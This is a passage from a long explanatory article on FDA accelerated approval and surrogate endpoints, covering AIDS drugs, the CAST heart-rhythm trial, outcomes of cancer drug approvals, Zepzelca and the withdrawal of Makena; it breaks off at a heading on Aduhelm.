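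The argument peaked over saquinavir, the first protease inhibitor, a class of drugs that block an enzyme HIV needs to make working copies of itself. In 1994 Roche was preparing to apply for accelerated approval when fewer than 300 patients had taken the drug, none for as long as six months. TAG and three other groups wrote to Kessler urging him not to invite the application yet. They argued that if the FDA accepted so little evidence for the first drug, no company would provide more for the next. Other activists accused TAG of trying to destroy accelerated approval and denounced the group for two days at an FDA hearing.

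The campaign helped to produce better trials. Roche doubled one of its main studies from 1,500 patients to 3,000. Abbott tested its own protease inhibitor, ritonavir, in a trial that TAG designed. Patients added ritonavir or a placebo to whatever older drugs they and their doctors chose, so nobody had to give up existing treatment to take part. In early 1996 Abbott announced that ritonavir had halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS. Harrington, who credits TAG with this, is not a neutral judge, but the result is good evidence against the claim that dying patients cannot wait for a trial that measures survival, because such a trial can be short when a disease kills quickly and a drug works well.

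Researchers were also replacing the CD4 count as the main surrogate with viral load. New tests measured this as the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood. Viral load measures the virus itself, which the drugs are meant to stop, whereas the CD4 count reflects the damage the virus has done. In 1996, researchers reported that viral load predicted AIDS and death better than the CD4 count did in 180 infected men followed for more than ten years.

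Concorde had shown that a marker could predict illness without reliably showing whether a drug helped patients. The protease inhibitors provided evidence that viral load could do both, because they lowered it much more than the older drugs did and also reduced deaths. Many patients' HIV levels fell by 99% or more. The FDA gave Merck's indinavir accelerated approval in 1996 on surrogate data, and a publicly funded trial confirmed the drug's benefit the following year. In that trial, 11% of patients who took two older drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 6% of those who also took indinavir. By 2002 the FDA was accepting lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for regular approval.

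### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

After a heart attack, damaged muscle often produces extra heartbeats, and patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors believed the extra beats caused these deaths, because an extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives. Encainide and flecainide suppressed them very well, and the FDA had approved flecainide in 1985 for a more dangerous rhythm disorder.

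The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study of 500 patients, which showed that the drugs controlled the extra beats but was too small to measure deaths, according to the trial registry entry at ClinicalTrials.Veeva. Enrolment in the full trial, known as CAST, began in June 1987 at 27 centres. Patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them.

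Before assigning anyone to a group, the researchers gave each patient up to three drugs in turn to find one that suppressed the extra beats. They recruited 2,309 people and found such a drug for 1,727 of them, or 75%. Only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to keep taking that drug or switch to a placebo. CAST was an unusually direct test of the surrogate because treatment had already succeeded by that measure in every patient in the main trial.

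After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 on placebo. *Preliminary report* (1989) put the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo, and the combined risk of death from arrhythmia or cardiac arrest at 3.6 times. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989. The final count, summarised by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo. The researchers continued testing the third drug, moricizine, until August 1991, when they stopped because of excess deaths.

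*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, accepts that the FDA was right to warn against flecainide after a heart attack but argues that doctors wrongly extended the warning to heart conditions that CAST did not study.

### How a drug can improve the sign and worsen the outcome

The FDA's 1992 rule describes two ways a surrogate can fail. The surrogate may not cause the outcome, or the drug may do other harm that outweighs the good it does through the surrogate.

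Both may have happened in CAST. Extra beats may be mostly a sign of a badly scarred heart, in which case suppressing them leaves the scar and the danger in place. Encainide and flecainide also slow the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In scarred muscle, a slowed signal can loop back to tissue that is ready to fire again and start a fast, self-sustaining rhythm. A patient's heart monitor can then show fewer extra beats while the risk of a fatal rhythm rises. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that arrhythmias and interruptions of blood flow were about as common on the drugs as on placebo but were more often fatal. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the drugs also increased deaths from shock after a new heart attack, and the investigators said the mechanism remained unknown.

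In the final data, 16 of the 743 placebo patients died of arrhythmia, so even if suppression had prevented every such death without side effects, it would have saved only about 22 lives per 1,000 patients over ten months. Encainide and flecainide instead caused about 48 additional deaths per 1,000.

### What separated the two cases

Without treatment, advanced AIDS was deadlier than the condition the heart drugs treated. Under the approve-now rule, with a possible gain of 22 lives per 1,000 patients and a possible loss of 48, a doctor should have been at least 48 ÷ (22 + 48), or 69%, sure that the heart drugs worked. In the 1986 zidovudine trial, the drug saved about 132 lives per 1,000 in a few months. A drug with that potential gain and the same potential loss would need only a 27% chance of working. Nobody knew the size of the loss in advance, but doctors knew that most heart attack survivors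 would be alive a year later and that most people with advanced AIDS were dying.

The surrogate for HIV drugs also had stronger evidence behind it than the one for heart-rhythm drugs. By the time the FDA reviewed ddI, it could use the zidovudine trials to compare changes in CD4 count with changes in patients' health. There was no such evidence for extra heartbeats. Beta-blockers reduced deaths after heart attacks, but they act on the heart in several ways, so this didn't show that suppressing extra heartbeats saved lives. No trial of any other rhythm drug had shown a significant benefit. Doctors had a convincing biological explanation, but the FDA's rule lists similar explanations that failed, such as the one for drugs that made weak hearts pump harder but shortened lives.

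Evidence that a surrogate predicts benefit may apply only to the kind of patients studied. The FDA warned in 1992 that a surrogate could be persuasive for patients with a short time to live but much less so earlier in the same disease, and Concorde later showed this for CD4 counts. A commenter had asked the agency to require proof that patients whose surrogate improved most also gained the most in health. The FDA declined because the first effective drug for a disease could never meet that test. Viral load met it only once effective drugs existed. Tumour shrinkage and amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, raise the same problem.

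Patients also depended on someone running trials that counted illness and deaths. Government bodies organised CAST and Concorde and paid for much of the testing of ddI and indinavir. Roche did not complete the ddC studies it had promised. CAST began two years after flecainide went on sale, and people outside the trial were taking the drug throughout.

Gregg Gonsalves, who worked with Harrington at TAG, regrets that opponents of regulation took up ACT UP's early slogan that the FDA was killing patients. In *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, a 2023 essay in The Nation, he says the activists' aim became "Access AND answers". The FDA's main incentive for companies to finish their trials is permission to sell the drug, so he would bring back large parallel track programmes, in which patients get the drug free but the company must still prove that it works before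 selling it. Companies say they cannot afford this. They made little use of the formal parallel track policy even at the height of the AIDS crisis. *Expanded Access and Expedited Approval*, an FDA summary, lists only one drug, stavudine, submitted under it.

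## What became of the cancer drugs approved early

Most of the evidence on how accelerated approval has turned out comes from cancer drugs. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) report in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* that these drugs received more than 80% of accelerated approvals between 2010 and 2020. The FDA usually relied on the share of patients whose tumours shrank, the same surrogate it would use for Tarvex.

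The agency approves a drug for a particular use, such as lung cancer that has come back after chemotherapy. One drug may have several uses, each with its own confirmatory trial, so it can fail in one cancer and lengthen lives in another. Researchers therefore count uses, which news reports often call drugs.

### Forty-six uses after five years

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) lists the 129 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023. Companies had had more than five years to confirm a benefit for the 46 uses approved by the end of 2017. For 20 of these, confirmatory trials had shown that patients lived longer or had a better quality of life. For 19, trials had shown neither, and the remaining seven had no results yet.

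Headlines gave the failure rate as both 41% and 57%, depending on how they counted the seven uses with unfinished trials. The JAMA paper's 41% is 19 failures out of 46 uses. OncLive (2024), a news site for cancer doctors, reported that 57% "failed to show clinical benefit", which is 26 out of 46 and counts the seven unfinished trials as failures. The 41% figure errs on the low side because its total includes those seven uses, which had no results yet. Among the 39 uses with results, 19 failed, or 49%.

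Based on this record, a reviewer might give a drug like Tarvex about an even chance of working. That is twice the 25% chance that justified early approval in the Tarvex calculation, so a failure rate near one half does not by itself show that the FDA approves cancer drugs too early. The result depends on how much the successful drugs help, which Liu and colleagues did not measure, and on whether someone finishes the trials.

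The FDA's record looks better because the agency accepts more kinds of evidence. Of the 46 uses, 29 had moved to regular approval and 10 had been withdrawn. Since only 20 had shown longer survival or better quality of life, at least nine of the 29 conversions were for uses that had shown neither. Over the whole decade the FDA converted 48 uses, 19 of them on the basis of longer survival. Of the other 29, 21 were converted on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies, seven on tumour shrinkage, and one despite a negative confirmatory trial. By May 2026 the FDA's website listed 124 cancer conversions and 31 withdrawals since the programme began, according to BioCentury's *FDA’s April approvals include slimmer label for Xpovio, two NMEs* (2026). Counting every conversion as a success gives a success rate of 80%.

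In the American Association for Cancer Research press release *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024), Cliff objects to converting accelerated approvals to regular approvals on weak evidence. After conversion, the FDA finds it harder to get further trials finished and to withdraw the drug. The permanent approval then rests on a surrogate that was good enough for a provisional one.

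Liu and colleagues also found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Some of this fall may be due to the study's cutoff, because the data ended in 2023 and a drug approved in 2017 could not have taken 9.9 years to be withdrawn. Over the same period, the time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, so patients and doctors waited longer for confirmation that these drugs worked.

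Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that also funds work on lowering drug prices, paid for the study. According to AACR, the funder had no role in the design or the analysis.

### When a trial cannot show longer survival

The strongest reply to Liu and colleagues was a signed commentary in the biotechnology trade publication BioCentury, *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice*. It collected headlines such as Bloomberg's "Americans Are Paying Billions to Take Drugs That Don't Work" and argued that the data did not support them. A trial that fails to show longer survival does not prove that the drug has no effect.

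The best example of accelerated approval is Gleevec (imatinib), which turned chronic myelogenous leukaemia from a fatal disease into a manageable one. The FDA gave Gleevec accelerated approval in 2001 and regular approval two years later, based on progression-free survival. Nobody has run a randomised trial designed to measure how much longer Gleevec patients live, and nobody will, because no patient would risk going without it. Two of the conversions to regular approval that Liu and colleagues highlighted as lacking survival data were for newer drugs against the same leukaemia. Patients with it now live so long that a survival trial would take many years.

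Other trials can measure survival but have trouble showing a difference. Suppose the 300 patients on chemotherapy in the Tarvex trial may switch to Tarvex when their cancer grows. If most do, both groups will have taken the drug, and they may live about equally long even if it works. Companies also often run the confirmatory trial in a different group of patients from the one that got early access. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the regular approval covered a different use, often an earlier stage of treatment. In *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), Julie Patterson and two colleagues at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies support, note that survival differences are harder to show in these less severely ill patients. They add that a drug counted as a failure may be as good as the standard treatment but not better. Such a drug could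 matter to someone who cannot tolerate the standard treatment.

These replies show that the 19 failures should not be read as 19 useless drugs, but they do not show that the drugs work. Naci and colleagues describe the link between survival and the usual cancer surrogates as weak to moderate, and cite research in which fewer than 5% of cancer drugs approved between 2000 and 2020 improved quality of life. The argument about switching also counts partly against the programme. If patients leave the comparison group because the drug is already on sale, early approval has destroyed some of the evidence that would have helped later patients decide whether to take it.

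BioCentury goes too far on multiple myeloma. It says that none of the 17 myeloma drugs approved since 2003 has been shown to extend survival, yet survival for newly diagnosed patients has risen from two years to ten. Naci and colleagues credit early access to myeloma drugs with several thousand extra years of life, though they counted survival differences even where chance could explain them. The rise in survival is strong evidence that the drugs together have helped, but it can't show which of the 17 did.

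Liu told RAPS that the programme succeeds in getting drugs to patients with unmet needs, and does not want to abolish it. The dispute is mostly over what the FDA should accept as confirmation of a drug's benefit.

### Adding up the extra years of life

Counting successes and failures gives a drug that adds two years of life the same weight as one that adds two weeks. Life-years gained captures the difference by adding up the extra time that all treated patients live. Suppose 30,000 people take Tarvex in the three years before its survival results arrive, and it lengthens their lives by five months on average. Early approval has added 150,000 months, or 12,500 life-years. The total excludes later patients because they would have had the drug anyway after a successful trial. It therefore measures the harm the FDA avoided by not delaying approval.

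*Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*, a 2024 study by Ágnes Benedict and colleagues at the research consultancy Evidera, estimated that early access to cancer drugs between 2006 and 2022 gave about 911,000 American patients about 263,000 extra life-years. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 life-years. The study covered 69 products with survival data, including some that were later withdrawn. It was funded by Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs.

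The 263,000 life-years gained across 911,000 patients average about 3.5 months per patient, with a range of about two to five months. Most of the gain went to people with rare diseases. Johnson & Johnson's *Cancer patients need more time. Accelerated approval helps give them that* reports 145,413 life-years gained among 264,061 patients who took drugs with an orphan designation, a status for treatments of rare conditions. That is about 6.6 months each, compared with about 2.2 months each for the other patients.

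Naci and colleagues made a similar calculation for Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. For 90 cancer uses approved between 2012 and 2020, they used insurance claims to estimate how many people had started each drug before its conversion or withdrawal, or before the end of 2020. They then applied the trials' survival results to those people and modelled outcomes to the end of 2022. The 178,708 patients gained an estimated 76,164 life-years, an average of about five months each.

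The researchers more critical of the programme estimated a larger average gain than those paid by a drug company. The two averages cover different years, patients and drugs, and Naci's may be higher because most of the gain came from a few melanoma and lung cancer drugs approved in the mid-2010s. Naci and colleagues also assumed that patients gained nothing from uses with no survival data, which makes their average conservative in that respect.

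Naci and colleagues still distrust the industry estimate. They say it left out 47% of the eligible uses, took its patient numbers from a private database without giving details, and relied partly on nonrandomized studies. It also ignored cost. Leaving out those uses affects the total less than it may seem, because they could have either added or subtracted life-years, but the 3.5-month figure covers only drugs that had survival data.

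Other models give much larger numbers. *Clinical Benefits of the Accelerated Approval Program in Oncology*, an abstract published by the health economics society ISPOR, puts the gain from ten breast cancer drugs at nearly 160,000 life-years among 233,305 patients, or about eight months each. That is 60% of the Johnson & Johnson total for all cancers. Naci and colleagues estimated only 1,648 life-years among 31,245 Medicare patients with breast cancer, about 19 days each. Different drugs, ages and years of follow-up explain some but hardly all of the difference. Life-year totals also depend heavily on how modellers extend survival curves beyond the end of a trial and what they assume about drugs without survival data.

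### One set of data and several verdicts

The gains behind the five-month average were very uneven. Three approvals accounted for 52,107 of the 76,164 life-years (68.4%): nivolumab for melanoma, pembrolizumab for the most common type of lung cancer, and pemetrexed combined with pembrolizumab for the same disease. Nivolumab and pembrolizumab are immunotherapies, which help the patient's immune system attack the tumour. The other 87 uses together accounted for about 24,000.

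Patients in the model gained at least half a year in 10 of the 90 uses, less than that in 35, and nothing in 41, and they lost time in the other four. Some of the 41 were counted as no gain only because no survival data existed. Patients who took these drugs early had fairly good prospects on average, but about half of the uses brought no measurable gain.

The data of Naci and colleagues can therefore support a favourable or an unfavourable verdict, depending on what one counts:

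| What one counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Uses with a proven survival benefit | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Uses that the FDA converted to regular approval | 51 of 90 (57%) |
| Patients treated for a use with a proven survival benefit | 80,885 of 178,708 (45.3%) |
| Patients treated for a use that the FDA later converted | 142,760 of 178,708 (79.9%) |
| Patients treated for a use that ended in withdrawal | 30,374 of 178,708 (17%) |
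| Extra years of life | 76,164 |
| Extra Medicare spending that went on uses with a proven survival benefit | $6.7 billion of $20.1 billion (33%) |

Johnson & Johnson complains that critics count drugs and not the patients who took them. The complaint is fair, because 30% of the drugs had a proven survival benefit but 45% of patients took one that did, since doctors prescribed those drugs more widely. More than half of the patients still took drugs with no proven survival benefit. That share was higher at the end of the period. In 2020, 17,455 Medicare patients started a drug for a use without a survival benefit, nearly twice the 9,517 who started one for a use with it.

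The share of uses that succeeded measures how well the FDA predicts from surrogates, and it shows that the predictions are often wrong. A patient deciding whether to take a newly approved drug cares more about the chance that this particular drug helps, and by how much. The total is the right figure for judging whether the programme has lengthened lives overall, and a few very good drugs can make it positive even if most of the others do nothing. Patterson and colleagues rely on this last point when they say the programme is working as intended.

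Success rates also don't account for how long each drug spends in the uncertain period. Three of the six breast cancer uses had a survival benefit, but those three spent an average of 16.3 months between accelerated approval and conversion, while the uses without a survival benefit spent 36.4 months before conversion or withdrawal. Many more patients therefore took the drugs that did not lengthen life, which is why the total gain from breast cancer drugs was so small.

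Early access also costs money. Naci and colleagues estimated that Medicare paid an extra $263,371 for each life-year gained, while American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 reasonable for a year in good health. The cost per life-year was $25,947 for melanoma drugs and about $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs. Patients pay some of the costs themselves, and taxpayers who will never take the drugs pay much of the rest. The study did not count patients' payments or the harm from nonfatal side effects.

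### Which confirmatory trials finish first

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers all 166 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to regular approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still waiting. The researchers also compared how long the 102 converted uses had taken to reach regular approval.

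| Feature of the drug or its trials | Median years to conversion, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory trial under way at accelerated approval | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| FDA gave the application a faster "priority" review | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Label carried a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| First trial showed only a low benefit | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Confirmatory trial showed longer survival | 2.2 | 3.7 |
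| Confirmatory trial showed better quality of life | 2.3 | 4.2 |

The best drugs tended to convert to regular approval soonest. Tibau told Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* that a long wait for conversion should worry patients and doctors. That advice seems sound whatever causes the delay. A company has good reason to hurry with a strong drug, but a strong drug also produces a clear result sooner, as ritonavir did against AIDS in six months. Tibau's study can't separate these explanations, and it compares drugs approved over three decades without adjusting for other differences between them. Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer and hospital group, funded the study through its policy institute. Arnold Ventures and other foundations supported some of the researchers, and Tibau has received speaking fees from drug companies. Kesselheim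 worked on both this study and the one with Liu, so the two are not independent.

The same pattern helps explain why the measured gain from early access is no larger. A very good drug moves to regular approval within a couple of years, and after that its benefits no longer count as gains from early access. A useless drug stays in the uncertain period while more patients take it, which is why the Tarvex calculation turned negative.

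Some companies miss their deadlines. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that 18 of 67 cancer drugs awaiting confirmation in the United States were past the date by which the trial should have finished, compared with 4 of 78 in China. Among 23 American uses approved on trials without a comparison group and later withdrawn, the average time on the label was five years and the longest was just over ten.

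Part of that time passes after the first negative results. Catherine Hwang of Oregon Health & Science University and colleagues, whose work Healio describes, followed four cancer uses that were eventually withdrawn. The first negative results appeared 12 to 113 months after approval, and withdrawal followed one to 47 months later. Doctors sometimes cut back before the FDA acts. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reported that prescriptions fell after a negative confirmatory trial even though the drugs were still on sale for other uses.

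### Zepzelca

Zepzelca (lurbinectedin) is a recent case in which the accelerated approval system did correct itself. Small cell lung cancer usually shrinks during a first round of chemotherapy, then returns in a more resistant form. In June 2020 the FDA gave Zepzelca accelerated approval for patients whose cancer had returned, because the drug had shrunk tumours in a trial with no comparison group.

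In the first confirmatory trial, Atlantis, combining Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug did not lengthen survival. In 2022, critics petitioned the FDA to withdraw the approval. Fierce Pharma's *In latest twist in Zepzelca saga, Jazz and PharmaMar lung cancer drug* reports that the agency refused because Atlantis had used a lower dose than the approved one and because patients still needed more treatments. Both reasons were fair. A trial of a different dose in combination with another drug does not settle whether Zepzelca works alone at the approved dose. But the refusal let doctors keep prescribing it for this use for about four more years while a second trial tested this.

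That trial, LAGOON, randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone at the approved dose, to a lower dose with the chemotherapy drug irinotecan, or to standard chemotherapy. Jazz Pharmaceuticals (2026), which sells Zepzelca in the United States, announced the results on 12 June 2026. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone, 10.9 months on the combination and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The risk of death was 19% higher on Zepzelca alone than on standard chemotherapy, a difference that could still be due to chance. Among the roughly one in four patients whose cancer had reached the brain or spinal cord, median survival was 7.1 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.3 months on standard chemotherapy, a difference much less likely to be due to chance.

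Jazz pointed out that patients in the chemotherapy group had done better than similar patients did in the past. If so, the older results that doctors had to compare Zepzelca with in 2020 made chemotherapy look worse than it now is.

Jazz said in August that, in agreement with the FDA, it would ask for the use to be removed from the label, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September (Attobrah, 2026, *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*). This was less than four months after the results but more than six years after the approval. During those years some patients probably took Zepzelca in place of a chemotherapy that would have served them at least as well. They did have fewer severe side effects, which affected 35% of patients on Zepzelca in LAGOON compared with 64% on chemotherapy.

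The withdrawal was also easier than most. Jazz had another approved use for Zepzelca, as a continuing treatment given with an immunotherapy after the first chemotherapy, and a separate trial had found that this combination cut the risk of death by 27%. Sales for that use were growing, while sales for the withdrawn use were already falling as a competing drug, Imdelltra, replaced it. Imdelltra had received regular approval in late 2025, which weakened the argument that patients had no other treatment. A company with a single drug approved for a single use would have had far more reason to resist withdrawal.

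Zepzelca supports both sides of the argument about failed trials. In the use that the FDA chose to leave in place after the first trial failed, the second trial also failed. But the drug does work in its other use, which fits a favorite saying of Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's cancer office, that "a failed trial does not mean a failed drug". In the Pink Sheet's *Pazdur On Accelerated Approval*, he opposed automatic withdrawal after a failed trial but accepted that the agency should explain its decisions in such cases to the public much better.

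### Could the FDA have picked the winners?

If three approvals supplied two-thirds of the life-years, a stricter FDA that had granted only those three would have kept most of the gain and avoided most of the cost. But its reviewers would have had to recognise those drugs at the start.

Tibau and colleagues suggest that they partly can. The researchers scored each use on a European scale that combines survival, side effects and quality of life. They propose that the FDA consider limiting accelerated approval to drugs with at least an intermediate score in their first trials. They could score 101 uses at that stage, all of which later converted to regular approval, and 62 of these showed only a low benefit. The rule would have delayed approval of those 62 uses until better data were available.

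The confirmatory trials suggest how many beneficial uses this would have delayed. Forty-six of the trials showed a high benefit, but only 39 uses had reached the intermediate score at the start. At least six uses that turned out to be very good must therefore have started with a low score, or at least seven if the one unscored use was not among those with a high benefit. The true number is probably larger.

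Tumour shrinkage separates good drugs from bad ones only roughly. Among the 23 American uses that were approved without a comparison group and later withdrawn, the median share of patients whose tumours shrank was 24% (the middle half of uses ranged from 15% to 47%). Among the converted uses in Tibau's study, the median was 38% (middle half 24% to 55%). Tarvex, at 35%, would fall within the middle half of either group.

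The FDA cannot reliably predict which drugs will benefit patients, so it has more to gain by shortening the period of uncertainty than by refusing most of the drugs. When Naci and colleagues limited early access in their model to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per life-year fell by about a third, to $178,728. Tibau and colleagues want the FDA to use its new power to require that the confirmatory trial be under way, or even fully recruited, before approval. Full recruitment would keep early sales from slowing enrolment.

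Payment could also give companies more reason to prove that their drugs lengthen life. Naci and colleagues note that the price of a cancer drug does not rise when a trial proves this, so companies gain little from proving it. They suggest that Medicare pay less until the proof arrives. Patterson and colleagues want insurers to make these drugs easier to get, and argue that restricting them defeats the purpose of insurance. A lower provisional price would still let patients have the drug, but it could discourage small companies from developing drugs, and none of these studies estimates how many would go undeveloped as a result.

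## Makena and Aduhelm, and how an approval is taken back

Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, had only one approved use, unlike Zepzelca. After FDA staff proposed withdrawing Makena, its owners fought the proposal for more than two years. Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, left the market without FDA action. Medicare would not pay for it outside trials, and its maker eventually discontinued it.

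### The trial behind Makena's approval

Babies born before 37 weeks of pregnancy are more likely to die or to have lasting disabilities, and a woman who has had one premature birth is at high risk of another. Makena is a synthetic version of progesterone, a hormone that helps the uterus sustain a pregnancy. Paul Meis and colleagues tested its active ingredient between 1999 and 2002 and published the results in *Prevention of recurrent preterm delivery by 17 alpha-hydroxyprogesterone caproate* (2003). They enrolled 463 American women who had already had a premature birth, and randomly assigned two-thirds to weekly injections of the drug and the rest to a placebo of inert oil. Of the women on the drug, 36% delivered before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on the placebo.

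The 55% rate of early delivery in the placebo group was a reason for caution. According to the FDA, the researchers had expected 37% of untreated women to deliver early and hoped the drug would lower this to 25%. The women on the drug therefore did about as well as the researchers had expected untreated women to do. Either the trial had recruited women at unusually high risk or the placebo group had been unlucky, and one trial could not show which.

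The FDA's outside advisers were also unsure in 2006 that a later birth meant a healthier baby. They voted 16 to 5 that delivery before 37 weeks was not an adequate surrogate, though most accepted earlier cut-offs. The drug's clearest effect was on births at 35 and 36 weeks, when an extra week matters least. FDA staff also worried that some early labour might be a response to something harmful in the uterus, in which case prolonging the pregnancy could hurt the baby. The agency approved Makena on the third attempt, in February 2011, after new research had shown that babies born a few weeks early do worse than babies born at term. The FDA required a confirmatory trial that measured the babies' health.

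### The trial that failed

*FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena* (Craven, 2023) gives the main results of the confirmatory trial, PROLONG, and Physician's Weekly compares the women in the two trials.

| | First trial | PROLONG |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 463 | 1,708 |
| Where | United States | Nine countries, with 75% of the women in Europe |
| Race | 59% Black | 88% white |
| Smokers | 22% | 8% |
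| Delivered before 37 weeks, drug and placebo | 36% and 55% | 23.1% and 21.9% |
| Delivered before 35 weeks, drug and placebo | 21% and 31% | 11.0% and 11.5% |
| Baby died or had a serious complication, drug and placebo | 11.9% and 17.2% | 5.4% and 5.2% |

Makena did not delay birth in PROLONG, whereas zidovudine did improve its surrogate in Concorde. The FDA's mistake was therefore less its choice of endpoint than its reliance on one trial, rather than the usual two, to show an effect on that endpoint. Its staff later said they would not have approved Makena by any route if they had seen the results of both the original trial and PROLONG.

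Doctors' confidence in the drug had also distorted the PROLONG trial. It began in November 2009, more than a year before the approval, but professional bodies had already recommended the treatment after the 2003 results, so few American women or their doctors would risk a placebo. The researchers recruited abroad, mostly in Russia and Ukraine, and finished about three years late. Makena's owners then argued that these women were too different from American women for the result to count.

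### Four years from failure to withdrawal

*Makena Withdrawal?* (Brennan, 2019) covers the early part of what followed. The rest of this account comes mainly from *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (2023) by Celia Witten, the FDA official who presided over the hearing.

| Date | Step | Months since the failure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | AMAG Pharmaceuticals, the owner, announces that PROLONG has failed | 0 |
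| October 2019 | The FDA's advisers vote 9 to 7 for withdrawal | 7 |
| October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal, and AMAG asks for a hearing | 19 |
| August 2021 | The FDA's chief scientist grants the hearing | 29 |
| October 2022 | At the hearing, a new panel votes 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale | 43 |
| January 2023 | Witten recommends withdrawal | 46 |
| March 2023 | Covis Pharma, the new owner, offers to withdraw the drug gradually | 48 |
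| April 2023 | The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist withdraw it at once | 49 |

The owner's right to a hearing explains part of this, but AMAG took only nine days to ask for one. The FDA took almost a year to act on its advisers' first vote, ten months to answer AMAG's request and fourteen more to hold the hearing. Witten spent much of those fourteen months settling disputes over documents and what to ask the panel. Withdrawal can be faster, even with a hearing. In 2011 the FDA removed the breast cancer use of Avastin, against its maker's wishes, 11 months after proposing to do so. Avastin stayed on sale for other cancers, and Makena, according to Fortune (2023), was the first drug approved on promising early data that the FDA formally forced off the market.

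Makena's owners gained from every month of delay. The Lown Institute's *What we lose when we approve unproven drugs* reports that the first seller, K-V Pharmaceuticals, charged 75 times the price of the generic version, and that Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, spent $700 million on the drug. Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey* puts the price at $855 a shot, or about $17,000 for a full course of 20. More than 310,000 women took it. AMAG made over $1 billion from Makena before the trial failed. Covis bought AMAG for $647 million after the FDA had proposed withdrawing Makena's approval, so it knew the drug was at risk.

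Many doctors had stopped relying on Makena well before the FDA acted. Covis reported that use had fallen by 45% since PROLONG was published. Five of the six practising obstetricians on the 2019 panel voted to keep the drug, according to AMAG, but at most one of the ten on the 2022 panel did.

Covis finally asked for time to let women finish their courses of treatment and to use up its stock. Robert Califf, the commissioner, and Namandjé Bumpus, the chief scientist, refused. According to BioPharma Dive, they wrote that there was "an insufficient demonstration of effectiveness to balance any level of risk", but left the drug centre free to let women finish their courses. Their order also ended the approval of eight generic versions, as the FDA (2023) announced in the Federal Register.

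### The arguments for keeping Makena

Covis Pharma argued in its briefing for the hearing that PROLONG could not have detected a benefit because the women in the trial were at too low a risk of early delivery. A drug's effect is harder to detect when few women deliver early. That would be a good reason to discount a trial whose results favored the drug without quite reaching significance, but PROLONG's results did not favor it. The statistician Susan Ellenberg made this point on the panel, and Witten agreed with her. Covis also cited a pooled analysis of several trials, published in The Lancet, which pointed to fewer births before 34 weeks. Chance could explain that result too, and it did not change the FDA staff's minds.

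In the New England Journal of Medicine, Michael Greene, Mark Klebanoff, who had worked on the first trial, and David Harrington made a stronger argument about race. They said that withdrawing Makena would leave Black women, who suffer most from premature birth, with no approved treatment because the drug had failed among white women in Europe. FDA staff replied that in the first trial the drug had worked no better for Black women than for others, so race could not explain the difference between the trials. In PROLONG it helped neither Black women nor American women. A later study of minority patients, *Progesterone therapy for prevention of recurrent spontaneous preterm birth*, also casts doubt on the first trial. It cites another study, of more than 800 mostly Black and high-risk white women, in which treatment was not associated with longer pregnancies. Records of past patients are weaker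 evidence than a randomised trial, but these records came from the women for whom doctors most wanted to keep the drug.

Covis then offered to restrict Makena to women at high risk, pointing to 87 of PROLONG's 1,708 participants who seemed to benefit. Searching enough small groups will turn up one where a drug did well by luck, and Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating". In an earlier filing, Makena's owner had chosen its high-risk group partly by picking hospitals where many women on the placebo had delivered early. This biases the comparison in the drug's favour, because at some of those hospitals the rate of early delivery on the placebo will have been high only by chance.

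Several panel members accepted that nobody had shown Makena to be useless, and this point carries some weight under the approve-now rule if the side effects are mild. But nobody could be sure they were mild. Makena can cause blood clots, and one study had reported more cancer among people exposed to the drug before birth, though the FDA considered that evidence inconclusive. Keeping Makena on sale would also have made it harder to find out whether it worked. Covis said its surveys showed a new trial would recruit more easily if the drug stayed approved, but the patients' representative on the panel said she would get Makena outside a trial if she could. FDA staff expected a new trial to take about ten years and thought it could not be done in the United States while the drug was on sale.

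The new trial would also have measured the timing of birth, and only an observational study would have followed the babies' health. Covis was asking for a second accelerated approval based on a group of patients chosen after the first approval's confirmatory trial had failed.

### Aduhelm's two conflicting trials

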